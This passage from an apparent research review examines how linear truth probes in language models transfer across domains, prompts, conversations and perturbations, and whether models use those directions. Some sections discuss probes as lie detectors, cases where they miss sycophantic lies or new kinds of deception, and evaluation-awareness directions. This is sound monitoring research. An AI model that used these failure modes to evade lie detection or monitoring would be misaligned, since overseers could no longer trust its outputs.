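Ying and colleagues also found a better way of comparing directions than the ordinary cosine. For two probes with directions w_A and w_B, they define

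cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all activations in the test data. They call this the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. The ordinary cosine is the special case in which Σ is the identity matrix.

The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the measure is the ordinary correlation between the scores. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their plain cosine is 0. If the activations have variance 9 along the first axis, variance 1 along the second and no covariance, the weighted cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The probes differ only in the sign of their weight on the second axis, along which the data vary much less, so they rank most statements in a similar order.

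By the main estimate, activations in these data vary along fewer than 100 of 8,192 directions, so differences between two probes in the remaining dimensions lower the plain cosine but barely change the probes' scores. Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The plain cosine was close to zero for most pairs, including definitional and empirical truth, even though probes transferred almost perfectly between those two.

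Near-perpendicular directions are therefore poor evidence of separate truth features. Azizian and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.59) between transfer and the plain cosine between directions, which Ying and colleagues attribute to the metric. This objection weakens the geometric argument for separate truths, but it does not affect the evidence from the failed extrapolation to a seventh task.

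Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of the close fit to future work, but interpreting the weighted cosine as a correlation explains much of it. The probe trained on the test domain separates true from false there almost perfectly, so its scores can nearly replace the labels. If another probe's scores correlate with those scores, they will also correlate with the labels. The weighted cosine therefore describes transfer well, but it does not explain why the directions differ. Computing it also requires a probe trained with labels from the test domain, so it cannot predict how a probe will do on questions without labels.

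### The effect of chat training

Developers make a chat model by taking a base model, which is trained only to predict text, and training it further to be a helpful assistant. Ying and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B. Probes trained on the FLEED types other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in both base models, and 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat models. The researchers suggest that the further training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of untruth in the model's activations, which might help explain why chat models flatter users more.

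The comparison makes it less likely that sycophantic lying is inherently different from other falsehoods, since the same kind of probe partly detected it before chat training. The explanation of flattery is more speculative. In the Qwen models, the change appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more strongly. They also fitted separate probes to each model, so a difference in transfer may come partly from the fitting. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends testing one fixed direction under all conditions, alongside refitted probes, before concluding that a representation has changed.

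In a similar experiment in 2024, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat further to judge correctness and applied their old probes to it unchanged. Accuracy on the unseen tasks rose from about 70% to about 75%. Training can evidently make true and false statements easier, as well as harder, to separate along an existing direction.

### Taking the pooled direction apart

The pooled probe's success shows that Llama-3.3-70B has a direction that works for all the domains studied. This direction could still be a sum of narrower ones, as (1, 1, 1) is in the example. Ying and colleagues used two erasure methods to look for directions of different generality.

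The first, Stratified INLP, extends iterative nullspace projection. It trains a probe on all the domains, removes the probe's direction from every activation and trains another probe on what is left. Each repetition gives a direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. After five rounds, it does the same with smaller groups of domains, and finally with one domain at a time. The first general direction had accuracies from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next ones also worked across all domains. Most of the single-domain directions found last were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere.

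These last directions are good evidence of domain-specific information, though some of that information may reflect a quirk of one dataset rather than truth. The authors acknowledge that model-written claims may contain spurious features.

The five general directions rule out the simplest version of the sum, in which each domain has exactly one direction of its own. In the example, removing the component along (1, 1, 1) turns the three true statements into (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3). These add up to zero, so no second direction can give all three a positive score. But if each domain encoded truth along five axes of its own, five perpendicular sums would be possible. Finding several general directions therefore doesn't establish that any of them is a single feature.

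The other method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), removes from the activations everything a linear probe could use to predict a chosen label. Ying and colleagues erased one type of truth at a time and retrained the probes. Performance on the erased type dropped to chance, while probes for the other types still worked perfectly in their own domains. Some transfers between those other types survived and others collapsed. For example, if erasing logical truth destroyed transfer from definitional to empirical statements but not from definitional to fictional ones, the first transfer must have relied on something that definitional and empirical truth share with logical truth, while definitional and fictional truth must also share something else.

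To summarise many such cases, the authors assume that the activation space divides into parts, each shared by a particular set of domains. Transfer from domain A to domain B is the total weight that probe A puts on parts shared by both, and erasing domain E removes every part that E shares. In the smallest set of parts that fitted their results, most were shared by three to six domains. They call this mathematical validation of the hypothesis, but that overstates the result because the calculation assumes the patchwork from the start. The calculation also doesn't allow negative weights, so it cannot represent an inverted transfer such as the AUROC of 0.28.

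The direct evidence from erasure still favours partly overlapping truth directions over a single truth feature. Ying and colleagues suggest that the universal direction may be a superposition of domain-specific ones. That could also explain why adding it to the activations did not make the model more truthful.

Perfect transfer between domains would not show that one direction covers every kind of truth, because the domains can share features other than truth. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for all six transfers between three domains, but every prompt for a lie used the same role-play template and every honest prompt was a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that its probe may have learned to recognise the template.

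Ying and colleagues do not report how their pooled probe performs on a domain left out of its training. Their cross-validation holds out examples but not domains, so the probe trained on labelled cases of sycophantic lying before it classified new ones. The FLEED probes, which were trained without such cases, scored only about 0.55 on the same data. Ying and colleagues warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new types of deception.

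Adding more topics to the training data may not help much. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the subject and structure of the training facts explained only 2.5% of the variance in the performance of deception probes. Liu and colleagues improved extrapolation by adding different tasks, so the training data for a lie-detecting probe probably needs more kinds of deception rather than more topics.

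## How task difficulty, prompts and conversation change the direction

The probes in the previous section failed when the domain or the kind of lie changed, but a probe can also fail when the subject stays the same. A direction that separates true from false statements about city locations may stop working if a statement requires counting, contains typos, follows a question or is followed by small talk.

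### Three explanations for a failed probe

There are three main explanations for a probe that performs badly under new conditions:

1. *The information is missing.* The model doesn't know the answer, or it hasn't worked it out by the layer and token that the probe reads.
2. *The information has another form.* The model represents it at another token, along another direction, or in a way that no linear probe can read.
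3. *The probe learned a surface feature.* Something like a particular word went along with truth in the training data and no longer does.

A linear probe can fail to separate true statements from false ones even when the model has stored all the information needed to tell them apart. Suppose some statements say that a list contains one French city and others say that it contains two, and the model stores the actual number on one axis and the claimed number on another. True statements then lie at (1, 1) and (2, 2), and false ones at (1, 2) and (2, 1). Both classes have the mean (1.5, 1.5), so the mass-mean direction is zero. No other direction works either, because along any direction (a, b) the four differences between a true score and a false one are −b, −a, a and b, so the AUROC is always 0.5. A linear probe can succeed only after a later layer has compared the two numbers.

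Training a new probe under the new conditions shows whether the information is still linearly readable. If the new probe also fails, a nonlinear probe, a probe at another token or the model's own answer may still reveal the information. Researchers can check for surface features by training a classifier on the words alone.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests how well wording alone predicts truth in the datasets of Marks and Tegmark. On most of them, it does little better than chance. A word-based classifier trained on both kinds of number comparison scored 0.49 on statements translating Spanish words, while the published probes on the 13B and 70B models scored 0.97, so wording can't explain the probes' transfer. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the word-based classifier scored 0.00, the 13B probe 0.07 and the 70B probe 0.55. The 13B probe therefore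 behaved much like a rule about words, such as "a large first number means true".

### From one fact to counting

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis and colleagues varied the number of steps needed to check a statement. They trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on nine tasks of 1,000 to 2,000 statements each.

| Task | Example | Result for a probe trained on the same task |
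|---|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | Near-perfect from layer 4 |
| Negated fact | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | Near-perfect by the middle layers |
| Two facts | Two city statements joined by "and" | Near-perfect by the middle layers |
| Counting over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | Near-perfect by the middle layers |
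| Counting over five cities | The same form with five cities | Improves late, to about 0.82 |
| Two counts over six cities | "Exactly 2 … in Germany and 1 in Greece" | Improves late; classes overlap heavily |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | About 0.65 at layer 12, strong by layer 25 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Improves late; classes overlap |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Improves late; classes overlap more |

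The task is easy with two cities because the model can check whether both are in France without counting. When Poulis and colleagues added a third city, performance dropped, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference. The boundary therefore seems to come from counting more than from the length of the list.

At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts transferred well to negated facts, pairs of facts and two-city counts, but poorly to longer lists. Training on a harder task didn't help much. A probe trained on two-city counts scored 0.57 on five-city counts, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city counts. A probe trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three.

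The second probe found information at the same layer and token that the first one missed, so missing information cannot explain the whole drop from 0.82 to 0.57. It could explain why the second probe reached only 0.82. All the factual tasks draw on the same knowledge of city locations, so the model probably has the facts, but it may have miscounted. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers. They also did not rule out nonlinear or distributed encodings, or an effect of statement length, which grows with difficulty. True and false statements about five cities are about equally long, so length alone can't produce the 0.82, but it could make a probe trained on shorter lists less accurate on longer ones.

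Difficulty, as well as gaps in the model's knowledge, may explain part of the difference that *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found between simple statements and exam questions.

The truth direction also accounts for much less of the variance in activations outside simple recall. At layer 25, its share was 17.0% for single facts and 29.3% for pairs of facts, but only 1.1% for five-city counts and 1.0% for one-operation sums. A probe trained with labels still separated true from false one-operation sums well, but an unsupervised method such as PCA would probably miss a direction that accounts for so little variance.

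The same difficulty boundary appeared in Llama-3.2-3B and two Gemma-2 models. All four models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so a larger model may count more cities before the probes fail.

### Asking the model to judge

Poulis and colleagues then changed the text around the statement, giving the model either the statement alone or the statement between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For the three simplest factual tasks, probes trained under the two conditions had nearly perpendicular directions, although probes trained with different wordings of the instruction were closely aligned with each other.

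Ying and colleagues showed that a low cosine similarity between two directions is, on its own, weak evidence that they represent different features. But probes trained without the instruction were also much less accurate on prompts that included it, at some layers for single and negated facts and consistently for the counting tasks.

The instruction did improve transfer from arithmetic to facts. A probe trained on one-operation sums averaged 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks without it and 1.0 with it. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred only weakly without an instruction but averaged 0.96 with one. Transfer to five-city counting, a harder task, stayed low under every prompt. After "Is the following correct?", a probe trained on three-operation sums reached only 0.59 on new sums of the same kind.

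The instruction seems to change the form of the information, rather than prompt the model to calculate sums it would otherwise skip. If the model calculated the sums only when asked, probes trained and tested on the same task should also improve under the instruction. Instead, truth sometimes became readable only at a later layer, or the best score fell. The model may prepare a yes-or-no verdict at "Answer:", in a form that sums and facts share.

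Two control experiments support this reading. The instruction without the "Answer:" cue left the directions close to those for plain statements. When a meaningless sentence ("Green table running bright") came before the statement and "Answer:" came after it, transfer also resembled that for plain statements. The full effect therefore needed both the instruction and the cue. It also varied between model families, and the Gemma models gained mainly in transfer from counting to simple facts.

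Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a direction depends on wording, using directions for whether a model registers that someone is testing it rather than for truth. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, keeping the task text identical. Pairing each evaluation framing with each ordinary-use framing gave 36 difference-of-means directions for each of ten models.

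Two directions built from the same pair of framings, but from separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different framings averaged only 0.37. Using more tasks would therefore not make the direction less dependent on wording. The choice of framing also changed the scores enough that, across four Qwen models, their correlation with the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94.

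Surface features of the text could also explain the scores. A classifier that only counted words distinguished the test prompts from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, so a probe's success on these data is weak evidence that it detects awareness of testing.

Noël points out that the mass-mean truth probe uses the same difference of means. But the figure of 0.37 doesn't apply to truth, because Noël's framings define the two groups being compared, while a truth probe compares groups defined by their labels under the same prompt. The experiments with "Is the following correct?" provide more direct evidence that the prompt matters for truth probes.

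### Premises and irrelevant text

A change in a truth score can be correct, since "The children are wet" may be true of one picture and false of another. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Stefan Schouten and colleagues examined such cases by placing premises before a hypothesis and measuring how the probe's score for the hypothesis changed. They used two datasets: SNLI, which contains descriptions of pictures, and EntailmentBank, which contains school science questions with supporting facts. They tested two sizes of Llama-2 and two versions of OLMo-7B.

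They trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses preceded by premises. They then replaced the premises with random letters or unrelated statements, neither of which should change the score. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on EntailmentBank. The last two columns show the average change caused by the irrelevant text divided by the change caused by a real premise, so 1 means the effects are equally large.

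| Probe and training data | Supporting premises | No premises | Contradicting premises | Random letters | Unrelated premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, hypotheses alone | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression, with premises | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Mass-mean, hypotheses alone | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Mass-mean, with premises | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

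Even for probes trained without premises, scores moved in the right direction on average. The activations at the hypothesis must therefore contain information about how it relates to the premises, and the probes must use some of it. But random letters also moved the logistic-regression scores about as much as real premises did. The measure uses absolute changes, so random letters may have raised the scores for some hypotheses and lowered them for others, which would explain how the probe still reached 93% accuracy. Training with premises roughly halved the effect of random letters for logistic regression.

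On SNLI, a variant of CCS trained without premises hardly responded to them, yet it reached 63% accuracy on labels that should depend on the premises. Earlier research had shown that a surface feature, the wording of the hypotheses, often gives away the answer in this dataset. High accuracy on SNLI therefore doesn't show that a probe uses the premises to classify a hypothesis.

*How Context Shapes Truth* measures how background text changes the truth direction in four models. The researchers told each model to support or reject a statement, with and without the text. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for the false answer from the activation for the true one, then measured the angle between the vectors they got with and without the text. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most closely aligned in the middle ones. The angle was larger when the text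 contradicted what the model had learned than when it agreed.

The angle between the two vectors doesn't depend on which answer is true, because swapping the labels for a statement reverses both vectors. The experiment therefore measures how background text changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to reject it. The paper interprets the result as a change in the direction of truth, but the experiment can't show whether such a direction has changed.

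### Short and long conversations

Bürger and colleagues found that truth probes transfer to role-play lies, but those conversations ended with the lie. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested what happens when the conversation continues. They put 5,202 true and false statements on six topics into three short conversation formats that ended with the assistant's statement, then made longer versions by adding unrelated small talk after it. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct.

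Logistic-regression probes trained on plain statements transferred well to the short conversations but very poorly to the long ones, even though the probes always read the last token. Training on a short conversation format didn't fix this, and TTPD, the classifier built on the general truth direction, also transferred poorly.

To fix this, they ended every conversation, in training and testing, with the same request to consider whether the conversation contained a lie. This greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations but slightly worsened transfer among short ones. A control request to count letters also helped, though less. Part of the benefit therefore comes from giving every text the same ending, and part from asking about truth.

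The remedy makes missing information an unlikely explanation, because the phrase doesn't reveal which conversations contain a lie. These models also process text from left to right, so later small talk cannot change the activations at the end of the lie, and a probe applied there would give the same score as in the short conversation. The small talk instead changes the information available at the last token, which is a case of the second explanation.

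Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations separately for each topic and format, so their results concern only the direction, not the cut-off. A detector for a single real conversation would also need the right cut-off.

The content of a conversation can affect the direction more than its length does. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B using yes-no questions about basic facts. Their training data included prompts declaring an "opposite day", on which the model should give wrong answers, so that the direction would not simply follow the model's behaviour. They then replayed conversations in which an assistant discussed its own consciousness or came to describe itself as a god.

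The probes still separated right and wrong answers to basic science questions, but their scores reversed on questions related to the conversation. For example, "yes" to a question about whether the model has subjective experiences moved from the non-factual side to the factual side. The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own replies, and it was much weaker when the context was a story clearly presented as science fiction.

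Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model's representations adapt to the role the conversation implies. A general failure on long prompts can't explain the result, because the same probe still worked for the science questions in the same context. Nor can a preference for the word "yes", since the questions were balanced.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers a possible reason for this sensitivity. In training text, false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so a model can predict text better by tracking how reliable the context is. Consistent with this, pretrained models became less likely to produce the correct answer when false sentences came before it.

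### Typos, word order and translation

Most of the probes described so far were trained under one condition and tested under another. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead trained new probes on altered statements to find out whether true and false statements could still be separated at all. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, reordered words the way Yoda does ("Much to learn, you still have"), negated the statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets.

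They measured how unusual the altered text was for a model by its perplexity:

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)]

N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe, a small neural network and the model's own true-or-false answers after six examples each had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. All three got worse as perplexity rose, with slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the network and −0.64 for the model's answers.

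The sign of the trend is more reliable than its size. Haller and colleagues report slopes of −1.76 and −0.53 for the network in two comparisons on exam questions with the same model. Perplexity doesn't account for every change. Translation hardly raised perplexity but lowered the AUROC considerably, while negation affected neither when the network was trained on negated sentences. The negation result agrees with earlier evidence that negation can make a particular probe fail without removing the information from the activations.

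Haller and colleagues trained each probe on the altered statements, so the drop in AUROC can't come from a surface feature that the probe learned on the original wording. The neural network's performance also declined, which makes it less likely that the information remained at the same token in a simple nonlinear form. The 8-billion-parameter model's own answers got worse too, which suggests that some of the information was really missing in this model.

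Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge is brittle. They found similar declines on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so missing knowledge alone doesn't explain the declines. But the model may not have understood the altered questions. A typing error in a name can make a known fact hard to identify, and automatic translation can change a question's meaning.

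The results for the largest model are also consistent with the second explanation. In the Llama 3.1 family, the neural-network probe declined much more steeply at 70 billion parameters, while the models' own answers became slightly more robust as model size increased. Some of the information that the probe missed at the statement's last token may therefore still have reached the larger model's output.

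## Whether the model uses the direction it encodes

A probe can miss information that still reaches the model's output. The opposite can also happen: a probe can find information that the model computes and then ignores. A successful truth probe is therefore compatible with three claims of increasing strength:

1. *Encoding.* A probe can decode from the activations whether a statement is true.
2. *Use.* The model's later computation depends on this information, so changing it changes the output.
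3. *Belief.* The information plays a role similar enough to that of a human belief for the word to be useful.

Accuracy and transfer, however good, are evidence only for encoding.

### Encoding without use

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 1 for English statements and −1 for French ones. If every later layer multiplies the first coordinate by 0, the output depends only on the language. A probe along (1, 0) has an AUROC of 1, but adding any multiple of (1, 0) to the activation leaves the output unchanged.

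Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, use a similar case to prove that two groups can be linearly separable at an intermediate layer without the separation affecting the network's output. A later layer with all-zero weights sends both groups to the same point. Real models are less extreme, but a probe can add up several features that no later layer combines, as the pooled direction (1, 1, 1) did for three unrelated domains. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and observe the output.

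### Shifting activations along a probe direction

Marks and Tegmark did this with statements about Spanish words. Their prompt contained two such statements with the verdicts FALSE and TRUE, then a third statement followed by "This statement is:". They measured the model's preference as

PD = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE)

They then reran the model and, at the end of the third statement, added a vector θ to the activations their patching experiments had picked out. Most of the directions came from statements about cities or numbers, so a successful shift would also show that the direction works outside its training data.

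The size of the shift matters as well as its direction. Marks and Tegmark scaled θ so that, by the probe's own score, it turns the average false training statement into the average true one. For a probe with direction u, this means

θ = [uᵀ(μ⁺ − μ⁻) / uᵀu] u

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are again the means of the true and false statements. For the mass-mean probe, θ is simply the difference of the means. In the earlier four-point example, that difference is (2, 0), while the classifier direction (2, −1) gives a shift of (1.6, −0.8).

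To compare probes, they calculated a normalized indirect effect (NIE). Let PD⁺ and PD⁻ be the average preferences for true and false statements without any shift, and let PD⁻* be the average for false statements after adding θ. Then

NIE (false to true) = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

If PD⁺ = 0.6, PD⁻ = −0.6 and the shift raises PD⁻ to 0.42, the NIE is 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. An NIE of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. Subtracting θ from true statements gives the NIE for the opposite change.

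| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
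| Larger than and smaller than | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction learned from statements about city locations makes the model treat false translations almost as if they were true. This is good evidence that the model uses something along that direction when it judges a statement. The three kinds of probe classify the translations about equally well, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how strongly its direction affects the output. Across all the true–false training sets, the mass-mean direction had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, though its lead was much smaller in the 70B model.

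Part of that lead may come from the scaling rule. Under the formula above, the length of a probe's shift is the length of the mean difference times the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the mean difference. The mass-mean probe therefore gets the longest shift, and a probe with a cosine of 0.5 gets a shift half as long. Because the table compares shifts of different lengths, it doesn't show how much of the lead comes from direction alone.

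The scaling rule might also explain a result that Marks and Tegmark call surprising. In the 13B model, adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probe more accurate on translations but reduced its effect from 0.71 to 0.26. In this model, true and false statements separate along opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison, so the mean differences largely cancel and leave a short shift. In the 70B model, they separate along the same direction for both kinds, and the effect hardly changed.

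### The direction from probable text

The 0.70 effect of the mass-mean direction from the "likely" dataset is harder to explain. This dataset was a control for text probability, and probes trained on it generally classify truth badly. Yet this direction changed the 13B model's verdicts more than twice as much as the logistic-regression direction from cities and their negations.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the effect may come from the test data. Truth and text probability nearly coincide among the affirmative translations, and the "likely" probes classify these statements accurately. Marks and Tegmark still list the size of the effect among the questions they could not answer.

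The result makes a high NIE weaker evidence that the model uses truth. The model might judge a translation by how closely it associates the two words, and a shift that strengthens this association would then make it answer TRUE. Negated translations would be a better test. A shift that strengthens the association between "carne" and "meat" should make the model less likely to answer TRUE to the statement that "carne" does not mean "meat", whereas a shift towards truth should make it more likely to. The published interventions cover only the affirmative statements.

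### Steering towards correct answers

A model can also use information about truth when it answers a question, which is different from judging a finished statement. Ying and colleagues tested this with Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified, a set with checked answers. They paired each correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

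diff = log P(a⁺ | question) − log P(a⁻ | question)

They then shifted the activations at layer 15 and recorded how this difference changed. They made the shift by altering a constant inside the layer, so it applied to every token, whereas Marks and Tegmark had shifted activations only at the end of a statement.

The experiment compared one domain-general direction with 14 domain-specific ones, which Ying and colleagues had extracted with their erasure procedure. The specific directions raised the difference between the two answers' log probabilities by 0.05 on average, and the general one lowered it by 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, the ratio of the two probabilities rose by about 5% with the specific directions and fell by about 7% with the general one.

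The effects were larger on questions where the model was already confident in the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11 in the most confident tenth. They were minimal where the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability. The helpful directions mainly lowered the probability of the wrong answer, while the general direction raised the probability of both answers, especially the wrong one.

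Ying and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the choice of questions. SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, as did the training data for most of the specific directions, but the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lies. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation.

Their other explanation is incomplete. It holds that the general direction is a superposition of domain-specific directions and that only these affect the output. But their procedure makes the 14 specific directions perpendicular to the general one, so the general direction cannot be a sum of those 14. If it were a sum of other directions that each help, a small shift along it should also help, since the effects of small shifts roughly add up. For the explanation to hold, some of the components would have to be harmful, as the sycophancy direction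 was.

The type of probe is another possible explanation. Ying and colleagues used logistic regression in their main experiments, and a classifier's direction can include corrections that move the model's own feature the wrong way. EleutherAI's guarantee about the sign of the effect covers only the difference of means. A harmful shift along a classifier direction is therefore weak evidence that the model uses no general truth feature.

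The effects were modest and changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers. The experiment used only one model, one layer and one set of questions. It does not contradict the results of Marks and Tegmark, because a model may use a direction to judge a statement it is given without using it to choose an answer. Ying and colleagues define truth directions by encoding alone, so by their definition a general direction exists even if the model doesn't use it. They propose that such a direction may be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

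### Why predicting text might produce a truth code

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues describe one way a model trained only to predict words could come to represent truth linearly. They start from the hypothesis that false statements tend to occur together.

The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each mentioned event happened. About 2.1% of the mentions were certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because an event also counts as false when an article correctly reports that it did not happen.

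The toy data consists of sequences x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct; otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can then use the first pair to predict y′, because if y is wrong, y′ is probably wrong too.

Without tracking whether the sequence is true, the best such a model can do is to give the correct y′ a probability of about ρ and spread the rest evenly. If it does track this, it can be certain in true sequences and spread its guesses evenly in false ones. With very many possible attributes, the average saving in prediction loss is

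H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, and still about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The toy model has a single attention layer, which combines what it retrieves from the first subject and the first attribute. Write e for the vectors that represent subjects and u for those that represent attributes. If all strengths are set to 1, the retrieved sum is

−e(x) + e(subject that goes with y) + u(attribute stored for x) − u(y)

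If y is the right attribute for x, the four terms sum to zero. If not, four perpendicular terms of length 1 remain, and their sum has length 2. A linear probe cannot yet separate the true activations from the false ones, because the true activations lie in the middle of the false ones.

The next step, normalization, divides the whole vector by its length. Suppose the vector also has a constant component of 1. In a true sequence the total length is 1, so this component stays at 1. In a false sequence the total length is √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24, so the component shrinks to about 0.45. A linear probe can separate the two with a cut-off between these values. The same rescaling makes the model more confident about y′ after a true pair, so in this model one mechanism both encodes truth and uses it.

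When Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on such data with ρ = 0.99, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. A linear truth code appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, at about the time the model became less confident after false pairs. Small transformers trained on English sentences about one type of fact went through the same two phases.

Llama-3-8B read two sentences about which languages people speak and then completed a third. The correct answer was less than a quarter as probable when the first two sentences were false as when they were true. Adding the mean difference between activations on true and false statements at layer 11 tended to raise this probability, even after false sentences. This truth direction affected which fact the model produced, but it came from the same type of fact, so the experiment doesn't test a general truth direction.

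The paper stresses that this is only one possible mechanism and that there are probably others. Each of its English-language models learned a single type of fact, so the results don't explain why a direction would carry over from cities to numbers. In the toy model, "truth" also means agreement with the attribute that the training data most often gives for a subject, so the model would encode a widely repeated error as true.

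### From use to belief

Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question. Some critics argue that a model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts the next token. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, replies that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make money. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text, as it does in the toy model.

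They are more sceptical that probes can answer it. Researchers can train a supervised probe only on statements whose truth they know, and on those statements truth coincides with properties such as "true and easy to verify online". More training data can rule out some of these alternatives, but not all of them if the labels are to stay reliable.

Logical consistency does not isolate truth either, as Farquhar and colleagues proved for CCS. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of the property "true and commonly believed". The probabilities that a statement has and lacks this property also add up to 1, so a CCS probe could track it instead of truth. Requiring consistency across more complex sentences would rule out some alternatives. For example, if 60% of people believe A, 60% believe B, and only 20% believe both, a probe for majority belief would accept A and B separately but reject "A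 and B". But the statements that are true in a consistent work of fiction are logically consistent with one another, so no consistency test could distinguish them from statements that are true in reality.

Like Fry and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann warn against reading a probe's output as the model's degree of belief. Training penalises the probe's errors without regard to the model's uncertainty. Even if a model were 60% confident in a statement, CCS would push the probe's output towards 0 or 1.

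*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and none is enough on its own.

*Accuracy* means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language would similarly start by assuming that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Truth directions meet this standard for simple facts, where probes are often nearly perfect. Accuracy cannot be the whole test, because a model can have false beliefs. A probe that reads those beliefs should reproduce the errors, even though this lowers its accuracy against the labels.

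*Coherence* requires the decoded beliefs to be logically consistent, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. The general direction t_G works well on negated statements but less reliably on conjunctions and disjunctions. A high AUROC does not establish coherence, because it can hide differences in the best cut-off between types of sentence. The best cut-off for TTPD differs slightly between affirmative and negated sentences, so a probe with a single cut-off could accept both a statement and its negation.

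*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across domains. A direction that reverses from one subject to another would fail, even if it separated true from false in both. Herrmann and Levinstein took the different directions for statements about cities and their negations as weak evidence against uniformity. Later work largely resolved that case, but probes still transfer poorly to sycophantic lies and to many of a model's own mistakes. Uniformity is partly a practical standard, because researchers can make little use of a belief they cannot locate in a new domain. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a method that reads different layers for simple and complex sentences, provided it can determine in advance which layer to read.

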